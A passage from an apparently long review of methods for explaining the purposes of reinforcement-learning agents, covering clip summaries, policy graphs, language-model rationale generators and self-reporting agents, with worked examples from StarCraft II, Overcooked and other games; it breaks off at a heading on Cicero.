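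For agents with Q-values, riskiness is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses. Sequeira and colleagues' StarCraft II agent had no Q-values, so they used the difference in probability between its two most likely actions. This measures how strongly the agent prefers one action, which can be very different from how much the choice affects the outcome. For example, an agent that raises its depots with a probability of 0.99 gets a high riskiness score even if raising them makes no difference to the match.

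In an earlier study, Sequeira and Gervasio showed people clips chosen by measures of this kind. People understood the agent's abilities and limitations better from clips chosen by some measures than by others, and a mixture of measures helped. This result also concerns the agent's competence rather than its purpose.

Incongruity comes closest to showing what an agent expected. If AlphaStar's value estimate fell sharply once the attackers were inside, this would suggest that the agent had not expected them to get in. But the estimate predicts only the result of the match, so something else that happened at the same moment might have caused the fall.

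One way to compare two agents is to watch a summary of each. Amitai and Amir (2022) argue in *I Don't Think So* that this works poorly because the program summarises each agent without reference to the other. They instead choose clips of situations in which the two agents would act differently.

Such clips can help to distinguish explanations if the investigator already understands one of the agents. The version of AlphaStar that had only imitated human players is a natural choice. Situations where it and the final version acted differently would show what reinforcement learning had changed. If both versions raised their depots with attackers inside, the clips would omit that action, and the omission would be evidence that AlphaStar copied it from human players.

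### Finding strategies in StarCraft II matches

A summary can also state a pattern in words or symbols, so that viewers don't have to find it themselves. One way is to train a decision tree to copy the policy. Another is to search recorded matches for rules that fit them, as Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) did in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*.

In their StarCraft II task, an agent had to destroy an enemy command centre. Obstacles sometimes blocked the way, and the agent could first capture other buildings to gain reinforcements. The most useful building was the Starport, which gave it aircraft that the enemy could not shoot down. The researchers recorded 1,000 matches each by a trained agent, a scripted expert and an agent that acted at random. They described every step with 51 features, such as "the command centre has defenders" or "ground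 units are attacking the command centre".

The program first sorts the matches into groups. It represents each match by how often and how early each condition holds, and by which actions tend to follow which, then puts similar matches together. For each group, it searches for formulas of two kinds:

- A condition-action formula is true of a match if, at some point, condition $C$ holds and the agent then does $A$ for a certain number of steps.
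- An action-goal formula is true if, at some point, the agent does $A$ until $G$ holds.

Neither formula requires the agent to do $A$ at every step, because trained agents are seldom perfectly consistent. A setting of 0.7, for example, requires $A$ at only 70% of the steps.

Many formulas are true of almost any match, so the program prefers those that separate the agent from the random player. If a formula is true in a share $p$ of the agent's matches and a share $q$ of the random player's, its score is

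$$D = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

provided $p$ is at least as large as $q$. In one group of the expert's matches, its forces always got close to the command centre, while the random player's did so in half of its matches. This gives a score of $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. A formula that was always true of the expert and never of the random player scored 23.

The researchers had written the scripted expert's rules, so they could check the formulas against them. Under one rule, the expert attacked the command centre with aircraft alone whenever it had any. The program found a group of matches in which aircraft attacked the centre until it was destroyed. Under another rule, the expert did nothing if no attack looked promising. The program found a group in which ground units stayed idle for 200 steps while the centre had defenders and there was no Starport.

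The formulas were less reliable as evidence of purpose. In the group with aircraft, the best action-goal formula for the goal "friendly aircraft are present" had "ground units do nothing" as its action. Read as a motive, this would mean the ground units stood still to obtain aircraft, but the expert's rules show that it obtained them by attacking the Starport. The formula is true because some ground units were idle just before the aircraft appeared, and "until" requires only that one thing come before the other.

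The trained agent destroyed the command centre in 13% of its matches, compared with 52% for the expert and 4% for the random player. In one group of 158 matches, it captured the Starport and then attacked with aircraft, much as the expert did. In the largest group, of 535 matches, its units usually went for one of the other buildings and then wandered around the middle of the map.

Sequeira and colleagues explain this wandering in two ways. Based on the replays, they write that the units seemed to be trying to avoid the enemy. After the search for formulas, they attribute the wandering to indecision, because they expect the program would have found a formula if the behaviour had a purpose. But the program can find only purposes that can be expressed with its features and two templates. Its failure to find a formula is therefore weak evidence of indecision, and the agent may well have been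 avoiding the enemy.

### Strategies of cooperating agents

Teams of agents are harder to summarise because the pattern may lie in what they do together. In *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied agents that each control one unit in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles built on StarCraft II. In one scenario, four siege tanks fought four enemy units. In a harder one, four tanks also had to pass through eight points on the way to a target.

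Their program stores the team's actions in a memory network that merges similar events. It then combines neighbouring time steps, keeps the significant events and removes repetitions. For one winning match, this reduces 254 time steps to a list of 26 entries, such as "move north", "move east" and "attack enemy 1".

Participants in an online survey watched videos of five matches per scenario, with and without explanations, and rated the explanations for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. Overall agreement that the explanations were good was 86.67% in the simpler scenario and 83.33% in the harder one.

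These ratings measure how plausible people find the explanations, not whether the explanations are faithful or whether people can predict the team's next move. The list also gives no reasons for its entries, so participants may supply their own. A participant who reads that the tanks moved north and then attacked enemy 1 may conclude that they moved north in order to attack it.

### Graphs of states and actions

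A policy graph keeps more of the agent's behaviour than a list of moves does. Each node is a simplified description of the game state, such as "holding soup, facing the serving counter". The arrows from a node show how often the agent takes each action in that state and which state follows. An investigator can build the graph by counting these actions and the states that follow them in recorded matches, without access to the agent's network or its reward.

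Researchers first used policy graphs to answer questions about when and why an agent takes an action (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024). The answers describe the circumstances in which the agent acts, for example that a robot moves north when it has a part and is south of the delivery area. People usually want to know what the action is for, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add goals to the graph in *Intention-aware policy graphs*.

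They tested their method on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and deliver it. An investigator first guesses what the agent might want. Each guess, which they call a desire, consists of a set of states $S_d$ and an action $a_d$ that would fulfil the desire in those states. For the desire to serve soup, $S_d$ contains the states in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter, and $a_d$ is pressing the button to hand it over.

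For each desire, the graph directly shows how often the agent is in one of these states and how often it then takes the action. If it never takes the action in those states, the investigator can discard the guess.

The agent spends most of its time elsewhere, however, so the method also calculates how likely it is to fulfil the desire later. For a state $s$, this probability is

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{\text{paths } p} P(p)\, P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } p),$$

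where the sum covers every path through the graph from $s$ to a state in $S_d$ that doesn't fulfil the desire along the way. $P(p)$ is the product of the probabilities of the steps on the path.

In an invented example, an agent that faces the counter with soup in hand serves it with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise wanders back to the middle of the kitchen. From there, it returns to the counter with a probability of 0.8, stays in the middle with a probability of 0.1, and with a probability of 0.1 puts the soup down for good. Let $x$ be the probability of serving the soup from the counter and $y$ the probability from the middle of the kitchen. Then

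$$x = 0.9 + 0.1y, \qquad y = 0.8x + 0.1y,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.99$ and $y \approx 0.88$. Suppose that an agent with empty hands near a finished pot fetches the soup half the time, which takes it to the middle of the kitchen, and otherwise never serves any. Its probability is half of 0.88, or 0.44.

Paths in a real graph can loop forever, so the program starts from the states in $S_d$ and passes probabilities backwards along the arrows until the amounts become negligible, usually below 0.0001.

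The investigator then sets a commitment threshold between 0 and 1, and the method attributes an intention to the agent in every state where $I_d(s)$ reaches that threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the invented agent intends to serve soup when it holds some, but not when its hands are empty. With a threshold of 0.4, it intends to serve soup in both states. A lower threshold lets the method explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the attributed intentions go unfulfilled.

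To explain a single action, the method calculates how much the action is expected to raise the probability of an intention. In one of the paper's examples, an agent holds a dish in front of a finished pot. The method assigns a probability of 0.82 to the intention to serve soup, and calculates that picking up the soup raises this by about 0.01. It can also give the likely route: pick up the soup, go right, go down and hand it over.

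### When a likely outcome is not an intention

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built graphs from 1,500 matches per agent. Their best result came from a kitchen in which one agent had the pots and the serving counter to itself. With a threshold of 0.5, the method attributed an intention to this agent 77% of the time, and its expected probability of fulfilling these intentions was 91%.

These figures show how predictable the agent's future is, not what it intends. In the garage example, if an investigator had listed destroying Alice's car as a desire, the method would have attributed that intention to Bob.

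This happened when the researchers built graphs for a baseline agent that chose every action at random. The agent passed through a few states from which random actions were likely to fulfil a desire eventually, and the method attributed intentions to it there, even though an agent that ignores its situation has no intentions. Such states made up less than 0.1% of its time in one kitchen, so the error was rare.

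A test of intention requires answers to counterfactual questions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that policy graphs cannot provide these answers, because the graphs record only what usually happens. If an agent rarely or never took an action in a state, the graph has little information about where that action would have led.

A graph could still help explain why AlphaStar raised its depots. If the graph's states recorded whether attackers were inside or outside the base, it would show how often AlphaStar raised the depots in each case. Equal rates would support the explanation that AlphaStar acted out of habit. If the states recorded only that attackers were present, the graph could not show whether the rates differed.

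The choice of state description also matters in Overcooked. To check whether a graph had captured an agent's policy, the researchers let a new agent choose its actions using only the graph. In the kitchen with the divided work, an agent trained to play with an imitation of a human scored 108 points on average with its partner. When the graph left out the partner's position, the agent that used it scored nothing. With the position included, it did about as well as the original. Yet both descriptions gave similar figures for how often the method attributes an intention and how often the agent fulfils it, so good figures don't show that the graph has captured how the agent chooses.

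### Goals that nobody listed

The method can identify only desires on the investigator's list. The partner in that kitchen could not reach the pots or the serving counter, so it could never fulfil any of the listed desires, and the method could not explain any of its actions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding desires that suit its position, such as putting an onion or a plate on the shared counter.

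They prefer that people supply the goals, because a program that searches for them could pick up meaningless correlations, and somebody would still have to work out why the agent wanted whatever the program found. The method helps people revise their list by marking stretches of play in which no listed desire reaches the threshold, or one does but the agent fails to fulfil it.

In one match, the agent trained with the imitation human had no attributed intention for about 80 steps. The recording showed that both pots were full of soup and that the agent was waiting for a plate, which its partner did not pass. Later, the agent stood beside the serving counter holding soup but did not deliver it. It kept turning back to an onion on the shared counter and trying to interact with it, although its hands were full.

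The researchers suggest that the agent had learned to keep the shared counter clear because its partner needed space there to pass plates, and that it became confused because it had never held soup while an onion lay there. The goal of keeping the counter clear was not on their list, and they inferred it from watching the recording. An investigator could test this explanation by putting the onion on a counter that the partner cannot reach. An agent that clears space for plates would have no reason to clear that counter, so if it still failed to deliver the soup, the unfamiliar situation would be the better explanation.

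## Written rationales produced by a separate explainer

With clips and policy graphs, a person has to work out what the agent was trying to do and put it into words. A separate program can instead take the game situation and the agent's action and write a rationale, a natural-language statement of why the agent took that action. The agent plays no part in writing this statement, so the rationale can sound right without having anything to do with how the agent decided.

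### Sentences borrowed from human players

In *Rationalization* (2017), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues had 12 people think aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and then across a river by jumping between logs. The players matched their own remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs of a move and a reason.

The researchers turned these pairs into a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for any move. They then trained a neural network of the kind used for translation to produce such sentences from game situations and moves. On three maps with different numbers of obstacles, the network's sentences matched the right rule 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common rule.

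The rule scored as correct here is the one that imitates what a human player would say, so these figures don't measure whether the sentence gives the agent's reason. *Rationalization* notes that reinforcement learning agents do not learn to play Frogger as people do, which makes human reasons a doubtful guide to the agents' reasons. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes this work as an "existence proof" that generating rationales is technically feasible.

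Fifty-three participants watched three robots make identical moves in a redesigned version of the game. One robot gave rationales, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed utility values. Participants ranked the rationales most satisfying and the utility values least. If an agent chooses by comparing such values, as a Q-learning agent does, only the utility values showed what decided the move.

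A later version, described in *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), did not use the grammar. Its version of Frogger paused for ten seconds after each move and turned on the player's microphone. Software transcribed the player's explanation, and the player could correct the transcript. Sixty players supplied more than 2,000 examples.

The network received the layout of the board, the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left. One version saw only a window of seven by seven squares around the frog, and the other saw the whole board. They gave different reasons for the same moves:

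| Move | Reason from the window | Reason from the whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Right | To avoid cars to the left and in front | To be nearer the centre, with more time to react to cars from either side |
| Down | To avoid falling off | The middle log was not going to arrive in time |

Two explainers can give different reasons for the same player's move because they saw different amounts of the board. Conversely, if one agent moves right to avoid a car and another moves right at random, the explainer gets the same input for both and has no basis for explaining them differently.

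To test the sentences, 128 people watched five moves and rated three rationales for each: the network's, a random one from the recorded players, and the human rationale the researchers considered best. They rated, for example, how much each rationale helped them understand the agent's behaviour. The network's rationales scored significantly higher than the random ones and lower than the best human ones. The random rationales are a weak baseline, because they may mention a car that isn't there. More importantly, all five moves came from human players, so the ratings show that the sentences are plausible explanations of human moves but don't test whether they explain a trained agent's moves.

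Another 65 people compared explanations from the two versions of the network. They preferred those based on the whole board, by 48 to 15 when asked about confidence in the agent and by 46 to 17 when asked about a robot that had just made a mistake. One participant wanted the fuller explanation after a mistake because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". But the explanation comes from a separate network and doesn't contain the agent's own reasoning.

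Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues define a rationale as a justification based on how a human would think. *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents* states that rationales "do not reveal the true decision making process of an agent". Their 2019 paper softens this to "do not necessarily reveal". Both papers add that rationales still provide insight into why the agent made a decision. It is hard to see where this insight would come from, since the explainer network receives no information about how the agent decides.

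The undated paper argues that people, too, often lack access to their reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed, and that we accept these as some insight into the speaker's mind. This is a good argument for calling such sentences normal, but it also implies that some of the training sentences give the wrong reasons for what the players did. A believable remark may be enough for a companion in a computer game, which is the paper's intended use. A similar network trained on StarCraft players' remarks would probably explain AlphaStar's raised depots as an attempt to keep the enemy out.

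### Putting a decision path into words

An explainer can do better if it learns something about the particular agent. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first copy the agent's policy into a decision tree, a kind of surrogate model also used in the follow-up to the StarCraft causal graph. They train the tree on the agent's play, let the tree play, and then add the situations it reaches to the training data, paired with what the agent would have done in them. This helps because a copy that makes one small mistake can end up in situations the agent's own play never included.

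To explain a single decision, the program follows the tree from its root to the action and lists the conditions it passes, such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble". A language model then writes the rationale from this list, the action, a description of the game and three example explanations.

Their main test used a search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues them. The researchers wrote the agents' rules by hand, so they knew each agent's goals. "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. "Search" agents explore every room first. "Fixed" agents ignore all of this and move in a set pattern.

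The tree can reveal such differences. When a Search agent walks past visible rubble, its path through the tree mostly checks whether rooms are unexplored. A reader can infer that the agent is exploring and that the rubble does not currently matter to it.

The most informative test used ambiguous situations, in which a Search agent and a Rescue agent would make the same move now but different moves next. A human expert checked whether GPT-4's explanations named the right strategy. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote explanations without the path, some from a sample of the agent's past play and others from the current situation alone. Each figure for the Search and Rescue agents comes from 20 explanations.

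| Agent and situations | With the decision path | With a sample of past play | With the current situation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous situations | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous situations | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that the agent was trying to rescue people. This is a sensible guess about a rescue game, and scores were fairly good when it was true. The guess was always wrong for the Search agent, even when GPT-4 had examples of that agent's play.

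The Fixed agent is the closest match to an AlphaStar that acts out of habit, since it never moves in order to find or save anyone. GPT-4 still explained the agent's moves as part of a rescue. A language model that knows StarCraft and reads only that AlphaStar raised its depots under attack could easily make the same mistake.

In the published prompts for this game, the version with the path differs from the others in two further ways. Only that version warns the language model that the agent may not be acting optimally. It also gives the path in plain sentences, while the other versions describe each room as a row of ones and zeros. Both differences could have contributed to the gap of 90 percentage points, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

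The path also revealed the agent's strategy much more reliably than its precise goal. In the ambiguous Search situations, only 35% of the explanations named the right destination. When a Search agent was still several steps from its destination, 90% of the explanations named its strategy and 25% named the destination.

### What the tree can miss

The agents in these tests followed rules that people had written, and rules of the form "if there is rubble, go there" are easy to turn into a tree. A neural network's policy may not be. Even for these simple agents, the trees did not always choose the agent's action:

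| Agent | How often the tree chose the same action |
|---|---|
| Fixed, medic and engineer | 100% |
| Rescue, engineer | 96% |
| Rescue, medic | 87% |
| Search, medic | 88% |
| Search, engineer | 83% |
| Pacman | 78% |
| BabyAI (walking to a named object) | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues give an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action. This removes the obvious errors but leaves about a fifth of Pacman's decisions unexplained, which may include the unusual ones that people most want to understand.

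A model that matches an agent's actions may still base them on different cues. Suppose AlphaStar raises its depots when it sees attackers, and its workers always flee at the same moment. A decision tree could copy the action perfectly by checking only whether the workers are fleeing. A language model might then write that AlphaStar raised the depots to protect its workers. Separating the two cues would require a situation in which the workers flee with no attackers in view, or attackers are in view but the workers don't flee.

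The last step adds another interpretation, because the path is a list of conditions and the language model has to infer the goal behind them. A path that checks for attackers fits both a habit and a plan to keep them out, so the language model can still fill in whichever motive seems most plausible.

### What readers notice

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the explanations help people. Twenty-nine participants watched the search-and-rescue agents without knowing their strategies and predicted an agent's next move. They then read an explanation and predicted again. Some explanations came from the decision path, some from the sample of past play, and some from a human expert. Others only listed the path's conditions.

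Participants predicted significantly better with the written path explanations than with no explanation, the explanations from past play, or the bare list. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher, although the paper's main text and appendix differ on which comparison each figure belongs to. The path explanations and the expert's did not differ significantly, but they led to different results in only 16 cases, too few to show that they are equally good.

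Participants liked the path explanations better than the bare list but not significantly better than the explanations from past play, even though the latter had helped them less. In interviews, some participants acknowledged that an explanation from past play did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more, because it could have been valid for some other agent.

This directly shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The participants had evidence that the explanation was wrong about this agent, but it still satisfied them because it described a reason someone could have for the move.

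Participants also marked any statement they thought was false. Language models sometimes hallucinate, or invent facts, such as a victim in an empty room. Using the decision path made hallucinations less frequent. Adding a sample of past play sometimes made them more frequent than giving the language model no information about the agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language model makes more cautious claims when it has less information.

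Participants' marks had no significant relation to which statements were false ($p = 0.61$). Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, but the data are too sparse to establish this. The odds of marking a false explanation could be anywhere from a quarter of the odds of marking a true one to about ten times as high. Still, the study provides no evidence that readers can be relied on to catch invented facts, even in a small game whose whole map is on the screen.

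Invented facts did not generally make participants' predictions worse. An explanation can name the wrong room for a victim and still convey that the agent is looking for victims, which is enough to guess its next move. So better predictions don't show that the details of a rationale are true.

### Rewarding explanations that reveal the action

An explainer can be trained directly to help people predict an agent. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do this in *Translate Policy to Language* with a language model that never sees the action it has to explain. It reads what has happened in the game so far and writes an analysis of the agent's decision. Other language models then read the analysis and estimate how likely each action is. The higher the probability they give to the action the agent took, the more reward the explainer earns.

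Each sentence earns the change in probability that it causes. In an invented example, the agent has raised its depots, and the reader has to choose between raising them and leaving them down:

| Sentence added | Reader's probability of "raise" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | – |
| Attackers are close to the entrance. | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| The defending army is far away. | 0.85 | +0.15 |
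| A closed wall would keep them out. | 0.95 | +0.10 |

Because readers make mistakes, Yang and colleagues train a further network to generate the rewards instead of using the readers' estimates directly. They train it only on cases in which the readers favoured the correct action. They prove that if the readers' errors behave like random noise of roughly known size, these rewards can differ only by a limited amount from those that human readers would give. This guarantee concerns what people would infer from an explanation, not how the agent decided.

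One test used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the set of small battles that Wai and colleagues used to summarise teams of agents. GPT-4o was prompted to name the agent's action from each explanation.

| Explainer | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' full method | 76.4% |
| Best alternative training method | 72.2% |
| Readers' own estimates used as the reward | 64.0% |
| Trained only on example explanations | 58.2% |
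| o3-mini, with no extra training | 45.5% |

An explainer could score well just by naming the action it expects. When the researchers hid every explicit mention of the action, accuracy fell only to 74.3%, so the rest of the text was informative too. In their study with 45 people, participants did best with explanations from the full method, but those results are for mathematical word problems, not StarCraft.

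Hiding the agent's action from the explainer makes the explainer's mistakes easier to detect. The Frogger network and Zhang and colleagues' language model are both given the action, so they can generate a sensible reason for almost anything the agent does. An explainer that isn't given the action will sometimes justify the wrong one, and comparing it with the agent's actual action reveals the mistake. If AlphaStar does something strange, this explainer may well predict a sensible action instead.

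But a false reason receives the same reward as a true one if both lead to the same prediction. In the invented example, the sentence about the wall receives 0.10 whether AlphaStar was acting to keep the attackers out or following a habit. Training may even favour a false reason that describes a purpose, because a reader who knows the game can easily predict what a purposeful player would do next. The explainer also starts from example explanations written by a language model, o1-mini, which was told each action before it wrote a reason for it.

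### Checking what the text claims

Two papers from 2026 try to make such explanations easier to check. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to turn a user's question, such as when the agent will take a certain action, into a database search. A separate program groups the matching moments from recorded play, finds the conditions they share and puts them into a fixed template. The researchers also tried three language models for writing the text, but these left out some information and misreported some of the rest.

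The program then turns the text back into rules. Suppose the text is "AlphaStar raises its depots when attackers are near." If AlphaStar did so in 90 of 100 recorded moments with attackers near, the rule is to predict "raise" whenever attackers are near. The researchers can count how often the rules' predictions match the agent's actions. They can also use the rules to play the game and measure the results.

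This makes the text testable but leaves out the agent's purpose, because such a rule could describe either a habit or a plan.

*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) instead tests whether a language model understands the game. It uses seven environments small enough for a program to calculate exact answers, including a slippery four-by-four grid and the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The language model must say, for example, which action is best or which of two situations is safer. For each action $a$ in state $s$, the program calculates $Q(s,a)$, the highest possible chance of reaching the goal after taking that action. It marks the model's choice of best action as correct only if no other action has a higher value.

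The program also selects difficult questions. For the best action, it measures difficulty as

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{\text{number of best actions}}{\text{number of available actions}},$$

so a situation with one best action out of four scores 0.75, and one where all four are equally good scores 0. The strongest of three language models passed 85% of the tests and a medium-sized one passed 70%. The smallest, with a billion parameters, did worse than random guessing.

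Gross and Spieker call passing such tests a necessary condition for faithful explanations because, in their view, any explanation consists of claims about what is safe or what works. The condition is right for claims about the game, but an agent can act on a false belief. A faithful explanation of the poorly trained blackjack agent, for example, has to include its mistaken estimate of the risk of going bust. Explaining a habit also may not require any claim about which action is best.

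A perfect score also would not show that an explainer can identify motives. GPT-4 attributed a good rescuer's goal to the Search agent, which had different priorities. This error did not come from a misunderstanding of the game, and better knowledge of the game could make such mistakes more convincing.

### Is useful faithful enough?

Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee their explanations describe how the agent decides, but argue that an explanation need only be "faithful enough to be *useful*", and that how faithful it must be depends on its purpose and audience. People explain the behaviour of other people, pets and robots with rough mental models, which help them plan even when the details are wrong.

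The reply is reasonable but limited. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that an imperfect explanation can still have value. A medic who works alongside the robot engineer needs to know where the robot will go next, and the user study suggests that the path explanations help with that.

However, their own results show that a useful explanation may not be faithful. For the Fixed agent, GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly 65% of the time when given a sample of past play, because it detected that the agent moved north and south, but it never identified the reason for the next move. When given the decision path, it identified the agent's strategy far more often but predicted only 40% of its next moves correctly. Judging the explanations by prediction accuracy would therefore have favored the ones that were wrong about the motive.

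A false motive can also be useful for a long time and then fail without warning. "It runs right to get the coin" would have predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour throughout training, but not afterwards. Users would need to notice that an explanation no longer fits to know that it has stopped being faithful enough. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants noticed this and were still satisfied.

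The defence is weakest when people want to correct an agent, as many of the Frogger participants did. A designer who reads that AlphaStar raised its depots to keep the attackers out would conclude that it responded correctly but too late, and might train it to react sooner. If the action was a habit, AlphaStar would then raise the same incomplete wall a few seconds earlier, and the attackers would still come in through the gap.

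## Agents trained to report their own beliefs and plans

The programs that generated rationales for Frogger and the rescue game were separate from the agent, so their rationales were guesses at its reasons. Designers can instead train an agent to report on itself. The simplest way is to add a decoder, a small network that translates part of the agent's memory into words or symbols, much as a probe does with a network that has already been trained.

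A decoder's report, like a prediction that the agent never uses, can be accurate and still have nothing to do with the action. If AlphaStar counts nearby enemies only to decide when to retreat, and raises the depots whenever it sees a single enemy, a decoder could correctly print "twelve attackers at the entrance" just before the depots go up, even though the count played no part in raising them. The decoder shows that the memory contains the information, but not that AlphaStar used it for this action.

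### Replacing the agent's memory with its message

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, address this problem by making the agent depend on its own report. At each step, a typical game-playing agent combines its memory $m_t$ with a new observation $x_{t+1}$ to form a new memory, then chooses an action from that memory:

$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, m_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = h(m_{t+1}).$$

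An ordinary decoder computes a message $z_t$ from $m_t$, but no part of the agent reads it. An obvious repair is a "re-routed" decoder, which feeds the message back to the agent as an extra input:

$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_t).$$

The message can now affect the next action, but the agent gains little from using it because everything in the message came from the memory, which the agent still has.

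Causal Self-Talk (CST) takes away the memory and leaves the note. During training, it replaces $m_t$ with the agent's memory from an earlier time $t'$:

$$m^{(t \leftarrow t')}_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_{t'}).$$

If the agent learned something between $t'$ and $t$ and can't see it now, the message is its only source of that information. The method has three variants, which train the agent to do different things after the reset.

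- In CST-RL, the agent plays on with its old memory, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to earn as much reward as it can with the help of the message.
- CST-MR uses recorded play. It trains the agent to rebuild the memory it would have had without the reset, by reducing the squared distance $\lVert m^{(t \leftarrow t')}_{t+1} - m_{t+1} \rVert^2$.
- CST-PD also uses recorded play, but it trains the agent to act as it would have acted without the reset. It reduces $\sum_{k>0} \gamma(k)\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{t+k} \,\|\, \pi^{(t \leftarrow t')}_{t+k}\big)$, where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the second policy departs from the first and $\gamma(k)$ sets how much each later step counts.

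The choice between CST-PD and CST-RL affects whether the message gives the agent's real reasons. Suppose an agent has a pointless habit of checking the red room first. CST-PD trains the message to reproduce that habit along with the rest of the agent's behavior, whereas CST-RL would reward the agent for dropping it. Roy and colleagues note that CST-RL may work well only where writing a faithful message also helps to earn reward, as it did in their test.

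### Remembering where the ducks are

The test was a game called DaxDucks, set in a simulated building with five rooms. The agent starts each trial in the middle room, and each of the four outer rooms contains a duck. The ducks look the same, but each has one of four made-up tags, such as "dax" or "kleeg". An instruction tells the agent which one to collect, and it can read a duck's tag only by going into the room and looking at the duck. Touching any duck ends the trial, but the agent gets a reward only for touching the right one.

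The tags have a 10% chance of being shuffled between trials and otherwise stay where they are, so an agent does best if it remembers which tag is where. Roy and colleagues tried symbolic messages, which name a room for each of the four tags, and sentences about the tag in the current instruction, such as "The dax is in the red room." In both cases, they trained the decoder with the true locations. Every reset restored the agent's memory from the start of the episode, when it knew nothing about the tags.

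They then measured faithfulness in two ways. The first, correlational faithfulness, is how well the agent's behaviour fits its message when nobody interferes. Each time the agent is in the middle room, its score is the probability that the message gives to the room the agent visits next. If the message puts the dax in the red room with a probability of 0.9 and the agent goes there, the score is 0.9, even if the duck turns out to be somewhere else.

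Causal faithfulness is how well the agent's behaviour follows a message when an experimenter changes that message. To measure this, the researchers insert a message at the start of each trial giving a random room as the requested duck's location, and record how often the agent goes to that room next.

With symbolic messages, CST and both kinds of decoder had similar correlational faithfulness, so only comparing messages with undisturbed play would not have distinguished the designs. On the causal measure, all three variants of CST scored much higher than re-routed decoders, which scored only slightly above chance. Ordinary decoders cannot pass this measure because their messages cannot affect the agent's actions.

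Sentences worked less well than symbolic messages. CST-RL again produced the largest gain and CST-PD a moderate one, but CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning of the game or failed to make the message matter. Roy and colleagues suggest that sentences did worse because each covers one tag, while a symbolic message covers all four.

The researchers also tested whether the messages could help the agent. They shuffled the tags before every trial, which made the agent's memory useless, and inserted the correct locations into its messages. Agents trained with CST could use this information to find the right duck, so the messages can steer the agent as well as carry its reports.

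### What the duck messages leave open

The causal test resets the agent's memory when it changes the message, so it shows that the agent can act on a message without using its memory. In an ordinary trial, the memory is intact and agrees with the message, so either could be sending the agent to the red room. Changing the message while leaving the memory intact would show which one the agent follows, but an agent that has only practised with a blank memory may not have learned what to do when the two conflict.

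Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their version needs the reset. It also needs a message containing everything relevant to the agent's behaviour, which is feasible with four ducks but not in a full game of StarCraft II. They propose resetting the agent to more recent memories, so that it learns to combine a message with what it already remembers.

The training labels also limit what the messages can contain. The decoder learns from the ducks' true locations, which the game can supply automatically, so the messages contain only beliefs about the world. These can include false beliefs, as when a message names a duck's old room after a shuffle that the agent hasn't discovered. Roy and colleagues note that a complete answer to "Why did you do that?" might also include the agent's goals and plans, and they expect the method to extend to these with the right training data.

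That data would be hard to get for AlphaStar's depots, because people's labels would only be plausible guesses. CST would at least require the message to affect play. If AlphaStar had a blank memory and received the message "keep the attackers out", it would have to raise its depots. But it could learn to treat those words as a signal that attackers are near and raise the depots out of habit. The message would then pass the causal test without stating a purpose.

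### AlphaStar's strategy input

A designer can give an agent a plan instead of decoding one from its memory. Vinyals and colleagues sometimes did this when training AlphaStar, using a summary of a human strategy, called $z$, that they took from human replays. It lists the first 20 buildings and units a player made, in order, and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game.

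During reinforcement learning, $z$ came from a randomly chosen human game. The extra reward for following the build order in $z$ depended on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. If $z$ lists a depot, barracks and a refinery, and the agent builds a depot, a refinery and barracks, the distance is 2, because matching the lists takes one removal and one insertion. Fixing $z$ to hand-picked strategies during training, such as an early switch to flying units, also produced 17 test opponents.

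Unlike a decoder's message, $z$ is an input to the policy, so an investigator can change it and see whether the agent builds something else. It can partly explain why an agent builds barracks early, since the plan puts them early and training rewarded following the plan. It doesn't explain what the barracks are for, because $z$ contains only the build order and not the purpose a human player may have had in choosing it.

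$z$ doesn't help with the depot game either, because raising a depot doesn't construct anything and so would not appear in a build order. AlphaStar also played its ranked matches against people without $z$, so there is no stated strategy to read for those matches.

### Cicero's plans and messages

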